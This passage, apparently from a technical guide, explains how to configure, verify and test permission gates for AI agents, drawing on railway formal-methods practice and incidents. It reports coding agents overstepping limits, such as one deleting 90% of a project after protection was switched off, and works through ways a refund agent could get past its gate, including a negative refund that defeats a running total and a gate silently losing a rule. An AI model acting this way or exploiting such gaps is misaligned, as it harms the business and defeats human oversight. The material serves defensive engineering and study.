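Users of personal assistants often set the rules for what the agent may do. In August 2026, Yan tested how well such rules protect the people who write them, with 113 participants who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those requests, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

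The first group approved or refused every action. For the second, a language model reviewed the actions and passed doubtful ones to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Review by a model | Own rules |
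|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about overreaching actions that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people with their own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. The difference from the group that had to approve each action is statistically significant, but the difference from the group with a model is not after Yan corrects for multiple comparisons.

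Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead ran under an "allow" rule. Users approved the other 133 when asked. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. If they had approved prompts at the same rate as the people who saw every action, they would have blocked about 61% of overreaching actions, roughly the same as that group.

The experiment does not show why they approved more. Perhaps having written rules made them feel that the assistant was already under control. The broad categories explain only some of the reluctance to choose "never". Every action that read private information was an overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any legitimate action there. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", though they could not have known in advance that all these actions would be overreaches.

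Nothing real was at stake, and Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule writers later, without random assignment, though excluding them gave a similar result. This is too little evidence to conclude that people should not write their own rules, but "ask" is clearly weaker than it sounds. The shop's policy of passing refunds above 200 euros to staff is also an "ask" rule, so it protects the shop only if staff sometimes refuse.

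### Missing controls and wrongly set ones

Correct entries help only where there is a control to configure. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, the agent had done harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

Zhong and colleagues do not separate missing controls from wrongly set ones, but their categories allow a rough division. One report can have several causes, so the numbers overlap.

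| Type of failure | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Missing control | Rules for the built-in file tools did not apply to shell commands | 77 |
| Control that cannot detect the harm | A filter judged the text of a command, not its effect on files | 52 |
| Wrongly set control | A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| Wrongly set control | A sandbox, which confines commands to certain files, blocked legitimate work or left files exposed | 41 |
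| Control switched off | The user let the agent act without approval | 80 |

People tend to report spectacular losses, so these numbers do not measure how often each failure occurs. But they suggest that both kinds of failure are common and that better entries alone would not have prevented all the harm. For example, a rule that covers only one tool cannot protect a file that the agent can change with another tool, however the rule is set.

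Controls that are too strict can also lead to serious damage, because users may turn them off. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had no setting that matched the task, such as permission to delete files in one folder for one afternoon.

Approval prompts can widen permissions too. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a single file. Codex showed a long command and offered to stop asking for approval to run "sed -i", which can edit any file. A user who accepts the offer to save time permits much more than the change they asked for.

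The shop's refund agent has no shell, so most of the controls listed as missing in the table don't apply to it. Its safety therefore depends more on its configuration entries being right.

### A checklist for the entries

The engineer who configures the refund agent can work through the following points before launch and again whenever a tool or service changes.

- Name every tool on the allowlist in full. If a wildcard is unavoidable, print everything it matches today and compare that list after each update.
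- Search the files and settings the agent can read for tokens and passwords. Count each one as a grant, whoever put it there.
- For each grant, write down the tool that needs it. Then use the payment token directly, without the gate, to attempt a transfer in the service's test system. The service should refuse.
- Ask whether the provider now offers a narrower permission than the one the agent holds.
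- Treat a tool without labels as destructive. Before accepting a "read-only" label, have somebody run the tool or read its code.
- Require every argument that affects safety to be present in the call, and never rely on a default.
- Put units in the names of arguments, and check a real refund against the bank statement.
- For every "ask" rule, name the person who will decide and make sure the prompt shows the customer, the order and the amount. Send an occasional test request that this person ought to refuse.
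- Find out which actions nobody can reverse, and ask the provider to delay them.

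## Checking configuration against formal rules

A person can work through a checklist for an agent with three tools. A metro line has far too much data for that, yet in the early 2000s engineers still checked it by eye. According to Lecomte and colleagues, they typically checked 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, which took more than six months. An earlier paper, *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012), gives the same time and number of items but only 200 rules. The data also changed during the check, as measurements from the finished line replaced the designers' figures, so a check could be out of date before it was complete.

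In Britain, errors in SSI's geographic data reached working railways and caused unsafe situations. Minkowitz, in *Rule-Directed Safety Validation of SSI-Based Interlocking Application Data Models*, blames manual checking, which misses errors, and simulation, which cannot cover every circumstance. The root cause of all the reported incidents was data that specified the wrong conditions for when points are free to move. Some railway authorities began to turn away from SSI, and Network Rail, which runs Britain's main-line tracks, required its suppliers to check new data with automatic tools. Minkowitz works for Alstom, one of those suppliers, and does not say how many incidents there were.

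Engineers have developed two kinds of automatic check. Formal data validation tests whether the data obey a set of rules, such as a minimum distance between two pieces of equipment. Interlocking verification tests whether an interlocking using those data could ever do something unsafe.

### A rule about balises

A balise is a beacon mounted between the rails that sends information to trains passing over it. Balises come in groups, and two balises in the same group must be at least 5 metres apart. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, use this requirement as their worked example. In logic, it looks roughly like this:

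For all balises a and b: if group(a) = group(b), edge(a) = edge(b) and position(a) < position(b), then position(b) − position(a) ≥ 5 m.

An edge is a stretch of track between two junctions or other nodes, and each position is measured from the start of its edge. The first half of the rule selects the pairs to check, and the second half gives the condition they must meet.

Suppose a group has three balises on one edge, at 1,200.0, 1,205.0 and 1,208.4 metres. A solver finds three pairs, with distances of 5.0, 8.4 and 3.4 metres, and reports the last pair as a counterexample. The engineer gets the names of the two balises and can go straight to the incorrect entry. On a small demonstration railway, checking the real rule takes about seven seconds.

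Even a rule this short is easy to get wrong. The solver stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so the rule has to express 5 metres as 500. Some early drafts of the distance rules ignored this scaling. A rule that compared the distance with 5 would require a gap of only 5 centimetres, and almost any group would pass. The rule also skips pairs on different edges, and Lecomte and Germain list checks across edges among those they still have to write. The formula above also never compares two balises entered at the same position, because neither comes before the other.

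The rules use B's set theory and logic. They are statements about a fixed set of data, so there is no program to refine and no proof about software. The method is therefore much easier to add to an existing project than the full B method, because nobody has to change how they develop the software.

BEA-TT recommended formal methods after La Milesse, but a rule that no speed may exceed the line's maximum of 320 km/h would not have caught the incorrect speed of 170 km/h, and neither would a comparison with the COTAGE file. To catch the error, the solver would have needed the speeds from the paper plans, or a list of the points installed at each crossover and their speed limits.

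### ProB and the second tool

The first tools for this work could calculate whether a rule was true but could not list every counterexample. ProB, developed by the University of Düsseldorf, can do both. Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel report that on a Siemens project for San Juan, ProB checked 226 properties and 147 further assertions in 17 minutes and found four that were false. Such checking had previously taken six months.

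Those minutes do not include writing the rules, which is still slow, skilled work. But engineers can rerun a rule whenever the data change, and many rules also apply to other lines. By 2020, according to Lecomte and colleagues, engineers had written more than 2,500 rules for metro lines around the world. The French railway SNCF expected to need another 2,500 for its main-line interlockings.

Banerjee, Cai and colleagues, in *A Tool-Chain for the Verification of Geographic Scheme Data*, describe a checker for ETCS plans at Siemens. It reports a pass, a failure, or "Manual Check Required" if its solver cannot reach a decision. A failure comes with a message, for example that a balise is 0.6 metres from a set of points when the minimum is 1.0. Checking one part of the rule about balises near points took 85 seconds on a plan with 237 balises. The paper estimates that a person would need 1.8 million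 seconds, or three weeks without a break, but this assumes that the person would do every calculation and take one second for each.

The solver may also have a bug that makes a false rule appear true. Badeau and Doche-Petit therefore ran every check for a metro system with two tools, one based on ProB and the other on Rodin, a separate open-source platform (*Formal Data Validation with Event-B*, 2018). Each tool checked several million numbers within minutes, and their results never differed.

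In *Checking Computations of Formal Method Tools*, Witulski and Leuschel (2014) went further and wrote a new program, PyB, to recheck ProB's answers. If the two disagree, a person investigates. PyB took about 1,000 hours to write and was still incomplete. It could confirm ProB's results on three of six models from Alstom. It also uses ProB's parser, which reads the text of a rule, so both tools could misread a rule in the same way.

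A second tool does not protect against a wrong rule, because both tools will evaluate it correctly. In Badeau and Doche-Petit's project, one definition should have produced a set of track blocks but always produced the empty set. Every rule that used it passed, because the set contained nothing that could violate the rule. A qualified colleague had to review each finished rule. Badeau and Doche-Petit found this review unreliable for complex rules, so they also tested those rules on small data sets with deliberate errors. They report that these tests exposed small mistakes of this kind.

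### Proving what an interlocking can do

SSI's geographic data contain conditions and commands, so checking individual values is not enough. In the example from the first section, the eastbound route lacked its condition on track section T7, but every name and number in the rule could still be right. Somebody would find the danger only by working out what happens if the westbound route is already set.

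The two kinds of check can be done in sequence. *Formal Modelling and Verification of Interlocking Systems Featuring Sequential Release* (Vu, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2017) presents a method for Denmark's new interlockings that first validates the description of a station. A program then combines this description with a general model of interlocking behaviour and a general list of safety properties, and a solver tries to prove those properties for that station.

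SafeCap, a tool that grew out of research at Newcastle University, works directly on SSI data. It translates the data into a list of every state change they can cause, such as setting a route or moving points. It also turns each signalling principle into an invariant, a property that must hold when the interlocking starts and after every change. For each invariant and each change, it then tries to prove that if the invariant holds before the change, it also holds afterwards. If this is true for every change, no sequence of changes can break the invariant.

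In the T7 example, the invariant might be that a section is never reserved for eastbound and westbound trains at once. Suppose T7 already has a westbound reservation. The faulty rule allows the interlocking to add an eastbound one, so the proof fails and SafeCap reports the rule. With the missing condition restored, the interlocking cannot add the eastbound reservation, and the proof succeeds.

This approach avoids examining the interlocking's 2^2,000 possible states. As Iliasov and colleagues explain, SafeCap checks each of its 55 invariants against each possible change. An interlocking typically has about 10,000 possible changes, so this takes about 550,000 small proofs. The slowest of three recent projects, with 190 routes and more than 112,000 changes, took less than five minutes.

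The invariants come from signalling standards, not directly from the two basic principles that trains must not collide or derail. Iliasov and colleagues consider it almost hopeless to prove the absence of collisions in the strictest sense, because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and some movements, such as coupling two trains, depend on staff. A successful proof therefore shows that the data comply with 55 principles, and confidence in those principles comes from experience and expert review.

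### What SafeCap found

In its first trials, SafeCap found all the errors its developers knew about. *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* (Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues, 2019) reports two real errors that other checks had already caught and 12 that the team had planted. The trade magazine Rail Engineer reports that trials also revealed errors the testers had not known about, some of which would have let points move under a train. The data containing these errors were not in service.

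By 2022, the team had used SafeCap on 26 British main-line interlockings, six as trials and 20 in live projects. Iliasov and colleagues sort the reported violations into four kinds:

- Errors that somebody had to correct.
- Vulnerabilities, where the data are safe only because of something elsewhere that a later change could undo.
- Intentional exceptions, such as letting one train approach another so that they can couple.
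- False alarms.

They do not publish totals for any of these, so the 26 interlockings cannot show how common errors are in British signalling data. For false alarms, they report only that the prover fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 provable statements. An interlocking with 550,000 statements could still produce up to 55 false alarms, and an engineer would have to examine each one. At the time, SafeCap only supplemented the manual checks and tests.

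The vulnerabilities are perhaps the most useful finding for people who configure agents. Taylor and colleagues describe an interlocking that set and cancelled routes at its neighbour's request without any checks of its own. This was safe as long as the neighbour had made the checks first, but an engineer who later modified the neighbour might not know that. The shop's gate could depend on the order lookup tool in the same way. If that tool returns only the customer's own orders, the gate might seem to need no check on whose order it is refunding. If a developer later extends the tool so that staff can search all orders, the refund rule is no longer safe.

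With Alstom's tool for Network Rail, an engineer describes an unsafe state, and the tool searches for any path through the data that leads to it. The search takes a few minutes for all the points in an area of medium complexity, but several days for a single set of points where trains cross between interlockings. Minkowitz notes that software could generate the descriptions of unsafe states automatically, but Alstom has an independent validator control them because that person is responsible for checking the right properties.

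### A language model that drafts the rules

Writing rules is now the slowest part of formal data validation, and language models may speed it up. In July 2026, Lecomte and Germain reported on a project at the French company ClearSy in which Claude, Anthropic's model, drafts rules for ETCS data. A solver then checks the data against the rules, and engineers review every rule before they accept it.

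They began by listing 147 rules from four ETCS specifications and noting which ones their tools could check.

| What the rule concerns | Rules | Can the tools check it from the available data? |
|---|---|---|
| Track layout and distances | 43 | Yes |
| Content of the messages that balises send | 45 | No, the tools cannot fully decode the messages |
| Behaviour of the equipment on the train | 30 | No, this needs a simulation of the train |
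| Operating procedures | 19 | No, these are not in the track data |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | No, other tests cover this |

So far, they have written 22 of the 43 rules, plus 60 that are not in the catalogue, mostly about whether the data are consistent with each other. Data that passed all 82 would still be unchecked against 125 of the 147 rules from the specifications, so a report that mentioned only the "82 rules" would make the check sound more thorough than it was. Reporting the coverage as 22 of 147 would show the gap. Of the 125 unchecked rules, 21 could be written next and 104 need another method.

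The first 42 rules have been fully tested on a small railway with deliberate errors. The test produced 28 passes, 7 failures and 7 cases in which the solver reported nothing to check. One of the last seven rules limits the length of loops, a kind of trackside transmitter, and the test railway had none.

In ordinary logic, a statement about every loop is true if there are no loops. A tool with only two verdicts would therefore have counted 35 passes, including seven for rules that applied to nothing. If the railway does have loops, the third verdict, "nothing to check", also shows that the data about them was lost before it reached the solver. That verdict would have immediately revealed the empty set in Badeau and Doche-Petit's project.

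Each of the seven failures matched a planted error. This shows those rules work, but the team had already thought of these errors. On a database meant for actual use in the simulator, the solver had run only three rules, with six balises, and all three passed.

The evidence about the language model is more limited. Lecomte and Germain report that it confused positions on one edge with positions along the whole line and wrote distance rules that were too broad, and that the tools or a reviewer caught these mistakes. They have not yet published how many drafts the reviewers rejected or how long the reviews took. Their main example of a caught error is a file that the ETCS simulator rejected because it lacked two checksums. The simulator might still accept a file with correct checksums and a dangerous speed.

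The solver and the reviewer catch different errors. The solver can find data that break a rule and reject a rule that makes no sense for the data. It cannot check whether the rule matches the specification, so the reviewer has to judge that.

### Matching the rules to the tool schemas

The shop's refund agent has so little configuration that any solver could check it almost instantly. As on the railway, the work is in deciding what to check. A first rule, in the style of the one about balises, makes sure that the entries fit together:

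The schema of every tool that a policy rule covers must require every argument the rule reads, and the rule and the schema must use the same unit for each of those arguments.

NOMOS already checks for arguments that a tool lacks. The shop's rule also requires the argument to be mandatory, to rule out hidden defaults. The unit check relies on argument names such as "amount_cents". If the payment service switches to "amount_euros", the solver will report the refund rule as a counterexample before any customer is refunded too much.

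The checker should also have a third verdict, besides pass and fail, for rules that cover no tool. If the shop misspells the refund tool's name in its policy rule, the rule applies to nothing, and a checker with only two verdicts would pass it.

### Comparing permissions with a ceiling and a floor

The second rule concerns what the gate allows, and Cedar, the policy language in AWS's gate, is well suited to it. Disselkoen and colleagues describe a compiler that turns two sets of Cedar rules into formulas. A solver then looks for a request that one set allows and the other does not. *Cedar* (2024) proves that the translation is sound, complete and decidable, so every difference the solver finds is real, it misses none, and it can always reach an answer. SafeCap's logic lacks this guarantee, which Cedar achieves by limiting what its rules can express.

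*AutoCedar* (2026) points out that many requirements can themselves be Cedar rules. The shop can therefore write a second, simpler set of rules as a ceiling. It permits order lookups, messages to the customer and refunds of 1 to 200 euros, and nothing else. The rule for the solver is then:

Every request that the gate permits is also within the ceiling.

Suppose someone in marketing asks for easier refunds for returning customers, and an engineer adds a rule that permits them without a limit. The shop's tests with 200 and 201 euros still pass because they use an ordinary customer. The solver checks every possible request, so it might report that a returning customer could get a refund of 201 euros. It would also report a new tool for issuing store credit, because the ceiling doesn't mention such a tool.

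Someone other than the author of the gate's rules should write the ceiling. In AutoCedar, a language model writes the rules, but they must meet a target fixed beforehand from documents that people have reviewed.

A ceiling alone is not enough, because a gate that blocks everything never exceeds it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, give an example of how far this can go. In their system, a language model drafts rules about a fixed list of facts, such as whether the task allows a tool or whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The Z3 solver then looks for facts r and a decision v that satisfy

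Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v).

The check looks for a situation in which the rules lead to a decision that violates a safety assertion. If one exists, the model revises the rules. Otherwise, the rules can go to an administrator for approval.

On AgentDojo, 3% to 7% of attacks succeeded without a gate, and none succeeded against ActGov with any of four models. With DeepSeek's model, ActGov reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 87.8% to 75.5%. Zhang and colleagues then used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Again no attack succeeded, but the agent completed 10% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 76.7% without a gate. The rules had passed the solver's checks, which covered safety but not usefulness.

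The experiments also do not show how much the solver contributed, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the system without it. The solver covers every combination of facts, but, as in VeriGuard, a language model supplies some of those facts while the agent is working and can get them wrong.

The shop should therefore add a floor, a third set of rules that permits refunds of 1 to 200 euros to any customer with a valid order. The gate must permit everything the floor permits. If an engineer forbids refunds above 100 euros during a wave of fraud and forgets to remove the rule, the solver will report, for example, a 150-euro refund that the gate should allow but doesn't.

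The same method finds rules that contradict each other. Suppose one rule permits refunds to gift cards and another forbids all payments to gift cards. The solver can search for a request that the first rule permits and no other rule forbids. It will find none, which shows that the first rule has no effect. Somebody then has to decide which rule the shop wants.

### Proving a limit over several refunds

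Neither the ceiling nor the floor prevents the agent from paying 200 euros twice for the same order, because both consider one request at a time. Suppose the head of customer service decides that larger totals must go to staff. The third rule is then an invariant, like those in SafeCap:

For every order o, paid(o) ≤ 200, where paid(o) is the total that the agent has refunded on that order.

This is true at the start, when paid(o) is zero. The solver looks for a permitted refund that would make it false. Under the existing rule, which only limits each refund to 200 euros, it might find an order with 150 euros already refunded and a request for another 150. The total would be 300, so the existing rule is not enough.

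A better rule permits a refund only if paid(o) + amount ≤ 200. That sum is the new total, so the total cannot exceed 200, and the invariant holds after any number of refunds. To apply this rule, the gate needs access to earlier refunds, and it must count each one before it handles the next request. Otherwise, it could check two simultaneous requests against the same old total.

This rule is still flawed because it accepts negative refunds. If the model proposes a refund of −1,000 euros, the gate permits it and lowers its total to −1,000, while the payment service ignores the request. The model can then propose a refund of 1,200 euros, which the gate also permits because its total rises only to 200. The customer receives 1,200 euros, but the solver finds no error because the invariant holds throughout. The solver's proof covers only the gate's own total, which no longer matches the money paid.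 The rule should require a positive amount, and the gate should update its total from the payment service's records.

### Planting errors to test the rules

A wrong rule can pass a wrong configuration, so the rules need testing too. Lecomte and colleagues describe railway projects in which independent engineers read each rule, then create data to show that it detects every class of error it is meant to catch. This is a kind of mutation testing, in which programmers make small deliberate changes to a program to check whether its tests detect them.

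Leaving out a rule is a simple version of this. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a gate whose rules also cover combinations of actions. For example, the agent may be allowed to read private files and to use the network, but not to use the network after reading a private file. The complete rules gave the right decision in all 20 test scenarios. Removing the rules about combinations and about tools that do more than they declare made the results much worse, so the scenarios do exercise those rules. But Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they acknowledge that the perfect score does not show how well the rules cover real use.

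People who did not write the tests tend to think of different errors. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, describe 12 checks for software that tracks an agent's sessions. Someone who had designed none of the test data specified ten faults, and the checks caught five. They missed three because no test data made the faulty code behave differently, and two because the faults corrupted internal records that no check examined. Xu and Tao then wrote a new check for each missed fault and caught all five, though this does not show how the checks would do against ten new faults.

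An earlier version of the same checks had passed the usual test by accepting a version of the software believed to be correct and rejecting one believed to be broken. Those checks still missed a fault that stopped the software from recognising duplicate events. A refund agent with a fault like that could pay a customer twice.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports a much worse result from checking tools against written contracts. In one small artificial test, the checker missed 225 of 229 changes that affected a tool's behaviour. Just over half of the misses (119) occurred because no clause in the contract covered the change. A suitable clause covered another 86, but the tests never brought the tool into a state where the change mattered. The last 20 crashed the checker. The same audit marks a tool as "untestable" when it cannot produce a suitable input, which serves the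 same purpose as ClearSy's third verdict.

The shop can plant the errors that earlier sections described and see which of its three rules reports each one.

| Planted error | Rule that reports it |
|---|---|
| The refund limit is 2000 instead of 200 | Ceiling |
| Someone adds a store credit tool without a limit | Ceiling |
| The schema changes from cents to euros, but the refund rule does not | Matching units |
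| The agent refunds 200 euros twice on one order | Total per order |
| The schema says cents, but the payment service takes euros | None |
| The payment token also allows transfers | None |
| The gate is running last month's configuration | None |

The three rules catch four of the seven errors. The shop could write a rule about the token if the payment service provides a machine-readable list of the token's permissions. To check the units, the shop still needs a real refund and a bank statement. No rule about the approved file can catch the last error, because that file is correct and the gate is using a different one.

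## Confirming that the running gate holds the approved configuration

A gate may not be running the approved configuration, however carefully people checked it. A failure of this kind occurred on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales in October 2017. Staff had correctly entered seven speed restrictions, but a signalling computer lost them all when it restarted. The signallers' screen still showed them in force.

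### Seven missing speed restrictions

The line has used ETCS Level 2 since 2011, so drivers read temporary speed restrictions from the cab display instead of trackside signs. All seven restrictions were near level crossings, where people need time to see a train coming and get across.

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, reports that just after 23:00 on 19 October, equipment on a train requested a stretch of track that the radio block centre (RBC) had by then given to another train. The RBC's program responds to such conflicts by restarting, and it was doing so 10 to 12 times a year. The signallers followed their usual procedure, and trains were moving again by about 23:19.

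Three trains ran over the line the next morning, and their drivers reported nothing, although drivers must read a weekly notice that lists the restrictions. The fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Its driver then reported a fault with the display, and a technician found that no train was receiving any temporary restriction. No accident resulted.

### One thread for the upload and the display

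A restart wiped the RBC's temporary speed restrictions, which it kept in volatile memory, but not its permanent speed limits. Signallers entered the temporary restrictions in a separate subsystem called GEST, which was also responsible for resending them to the RBC after every restart. The RBC then reported what it held, and GEST marked each restriction on the signallers' screen with green flags if the report matched what they had entered and red flags if it didn't. The signallers compared the screen with a printed list and clicked a button to unlock the RBC.

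GEST's program ran as several threads, or parts that work side by side. One thread exchanged data with the RBC and another with the signallers' screen. A third, the "Operation thread", passed data between them and made the comparison. RAIB concluded that this thread had stopped, so the RBC received no restrictions. The thread sent the screen only changes, so the screen kept showing the green flags from before the restart. The unlock button also worked when it should have stayed inactive.

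The two outer threads checked their connections every half second, and the checks passed, but nothing monitored the thread between them. In laboratory tests, the fault briefly produced an "unknown exception" message on a terminal in the equipment room, where nobody normally works.

A corrupted database had probably stopped the thread. GEST stored each restriction twice under the same identity, once in kilometres and once as a distance from the nearest group of balises. In the tests, the thread stopped if it read the database after a server reset and found two identities that didn't match. The restrictions had reloaded correctly after a restart on 27 September, so the fault may have been present for up to three weeks. It didn't affect trains until the next restart, because the RBC still had the restrictions in its memory.

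During that time, a signaller who tried to add or change a restriction would have got an error message, but no one could have seen the fault just by looking at the screen.

### Why a human check did not raise SIL 2 to SIL 4

ETCS requires SIL 4 for the speeds it enforces. The RBC met that level, but GEST was designed only for SIL 2. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. (Hitachi, the supplier at La Milesse, has since taken over Ansaldo STS.)

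The idea is sound if the two safeguards fail independently. Let u be the probability that the upload fails after a restart, and m the probability that a signaller overlooks a missing restriction on a correct display. The probability that trains run without the restriction is then um. With invented figures of 1 in 1,000 for u and 1 in 100 for m, that is 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that a fraction f of the failed uploads have a cause that also makes the display wrong. The signaller cannot catch any of these, so the probability becomes

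u × (f + (1 − f) × m).

If f is only one tenth, the probability is about 1 in 9,200, and most of the benefit of the check is lost. More careful signallers would hardly help, because the probability would still be 1 in 10,000 even if they never overlooked anything.

The safety argument therefore depended on the upload and the display using separate paths, but neither the system nor the software requirements mentioned this. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements for a team in Spain, which probably did not know that the paths had to be separate. The display test did not include a failed thread either.

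The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to the problem when it raised a comment of the most serious category. It had seen no full independent assessment of the original GEST product, which was being developed for the high-speed line to eastern France. It closed the comment after receiving a review by the French railway SNCF, but the French system was still unfinished. Its engineers later moved temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart, because staff at a different site would otherwise have had to confirm them after every restart. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change on the Cambrian line but considered the signallers' check sufficient.

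### The repair

At first, staff had to re-enter every restriction by hand after a restart and run a test train before normal service. A later procedure required a second restart, after which staff checked the upload and confirmed it with a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also began checking daily that trains were receiving the restrictions.

RAIB made five recommendations. Network Rail, which owns the line, should define its own duties when it buys safety-critical software and improve how the industry learns from software failures. Hitachi should review how it identifies and tests safety requirements, including the need for separate data paths. It should also provide a technical solution that meets SIL 4. Network Rail and Hitachi should both make sure staff save the data investigators need before restoring service.

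RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) lists three of the five recommendations as closed and two as still open, those on the technical solution and industry-wide learning. Stewart (2024), writing for the rail regulator ORR, reported that both had closed by March 2024. The RBC now keeps temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart, and Network Rail has used this version since May 2022, more than four years after the incident. Tests showed that the old failure no longer occurs. But the claim that the system meets SIL 4 rests mainly on compliance with development standards, because tests cannot guarantee how software will behave in every case.

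Stewart's letter also makes a comparison with HS1, a British high-speed line with control equipment from the same supplier. When the signallers' system there restarts, it takes the complete state of the line from the interlockings, so it cannot keep displaying out-of-date information. When an interlocking restarts, it automatically applies all the remote protections in its area.

### A missing conflict zone in Hong Kong

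Safety data can also disappear when a standby computer takes over. Early on 18 March 2019, Hong Kong's metro operator, MTR, was rehearsing with 34 trains and new signalling on its Tsuen Wan line. The exercise simulated the failure of the main computer and its first standby, so a third computer took control. It let two trains onto the same crossover at Central station. One driver pressed the emergency stop, but that train was still travelling at 19 km/h when it hit the other, which was travelling at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

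The cause was a programming error, not wrongly entered site data. The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by EMSD, the government department that regulates railway safety in Hong Kong, explains how the error removed the protection. The main computer sent data to the third one ten times a second, but left out six kinds of data so that one bad value could not disable all three computers. These included the data for conflict zones, such as crossovers, which only one train at a time may enter. The third computer was meant to rebuild the omitted data from its own database and the trackside equipment. After a software change in July 2017, it never ran the routine that did this, so it had no conflict zone for the crossover.

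The design documents listed some of the data that the third computer would not receive, but did not mention conflict zones. The contractor never fully simulated conflicting routes after a switch to the third computer. When investigators later simulated the same situation, both trains again entered the crossover, so an earlier simulation would very probably have exposed the error.

### Blocking calls when the policy is missing

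On the Cambrian line, the RBC treated a missing list of restrictions as an empty one. An agent gate can fail in the same way. A Cedar gate that loses all its rules blocks everything, but one that loses only a "forbid" rule allows more than before.

Suppose the shop again forbids refunds above 100 euros during a wave of fraud. If the gate restarts without this temporary rule, the agent can refund 150 euros. Lowering the limit in the permit rule to 100 euros would be safer, because losing that rule would block every refund. The gate should also refuse all calls until it has loaded the complete configuration.

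Products do not always work this way by default. With Claude Code, a company can set central rules that each copy of the program fetches when it starts. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, if the fetch fails, the program uses the rules it last saved. If it has never fetched any, it warns the user and continues without them, although rules installed on the machine itself still apply. Administrators can choose a setting that makes the program exit instead, but then nobody can start it while Anthropic's server is unreachable.

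A company might accept that risk for programmers who need to keep working. For the refund agent, blocking is better, because a customer can wait an hour for a 150-euro refund or ask a member of staff.

Claude Code often opens the session while the fetch is still running, so even a successful fetch can leave a short period before new restrictions apply. The shop should start the agent only after the gate has confirmed its configuration. It should also check whether its gate keeps a copy of the rules for restarts. Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, can save its rules to disk and reload them if it cannot reach its server, but only if an administrator turns this on.

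### Reading the configuration back

An administrator's console shows the rules someone has set, but the gate may not be enforcing them. Claude Code can receive central rules from several places, including Anthropic's online console and a file on each machine. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that by default the program uses the highest-ranked source with at least one setting and ignores most settings from the others. The program gives no warning about the sources it skips.

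A security team could install a file that forbids access to passwords, and months later a colleague could use the online console to set which model the programmers use. The console takes precedence over the file, so the ban would no longer apply, even though the file would still be on every machine and match the approved version. The "/status" command would reveal the problem because it shows which source is in use and which ones the program has skipped.

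Someone has to run such a check everywhere the agent works. Sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, run on Claude Code but never fetch the rules from the online console, even if the user signs in with a company account.

With many machines or frequent restarts, a program should make the comparison. It can use a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the configuration that changes if any character changes. A separate program calculates the fingerprint of the approved configuration and compares it with the one the gate reports. For this to be a useful check:

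- The gate has to calculate the fingerprint from the rules it has loaded, not from the file on disk. Claude Code, for example, drops invalid entries from the central rules and applies the rest, so a file can arrive intact and still not be fully in force.
- The fingerprint should cover the allowlist, the tool schemas and the setting for log-only mode.
- The comparison must use the currently approved version, because last month's configuration was approved too.
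- The checking program should send a new random number each time, which the gate includes in its signed reply. Otherwise an old reply could look current, like the green flags on the Cambrian line.
- The reply should not pass through the software that installs the configuration, since one fault could then stop the installation and still report success.

### Calls that the gate must refuse

A gate can hold the right rules and still fail to apply them, so the shop also needs to send it test calls. The earlier review's tests, with refunds of 200 and 201 euros, are a good start, but they would not reveal the loss of the temporary limit, because the gate would still refuse 201 euros under the permanent rule. A test refund of 150 euros would reveal it. Each restriction needs a test call that no other restriction would block.

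The calls have to go through the gate that serves customers, since a separate test gate may have a different configuration. To avoid losing money if the gate fails the test, the shop can use an order that an employee placed with a company card. The test program should also check the reason for each refusal, because an expired token would block the 150 euros even if the limit were wrong. If several copies of the gate share the work, each copy needs its own test.

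The standby gate also needs these tests, and the engineers should deliberately switch to it while no customers are using the agent. The rule that limits total refunds on one order is especially likely to fail after a switch. Suppose the main gate has recorded 150 euros in refunds for an order and then fails. If the standby has the same rules but starts its totals at zero, it will allow another 150 euros, bringing the order's refunds to 300. The standby's fingerprint would still match, because the totals are not part of the configuration.

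To test whether the standby keeps the refund total, the engineers can refund 150 euros on the test order, switch to the standby and request another 100. If the standby allows the second refund, it has lost the total. The standby should rebuild the totals from the payment service's records before it handles its first call, much as the third computer in Hong Kong should have rebuilt its conflict zones.

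How often to test depends on what an undetected fault could cost. If the agent pays 30 refunds an hour and the gate has lost the temporary limit, the shop could overpay by up to 100 euros on each, or 3,000 euros an hour. A test that takes a few seconds is worth running every hour to limit that loss.

### Grants that survive their withdrawal

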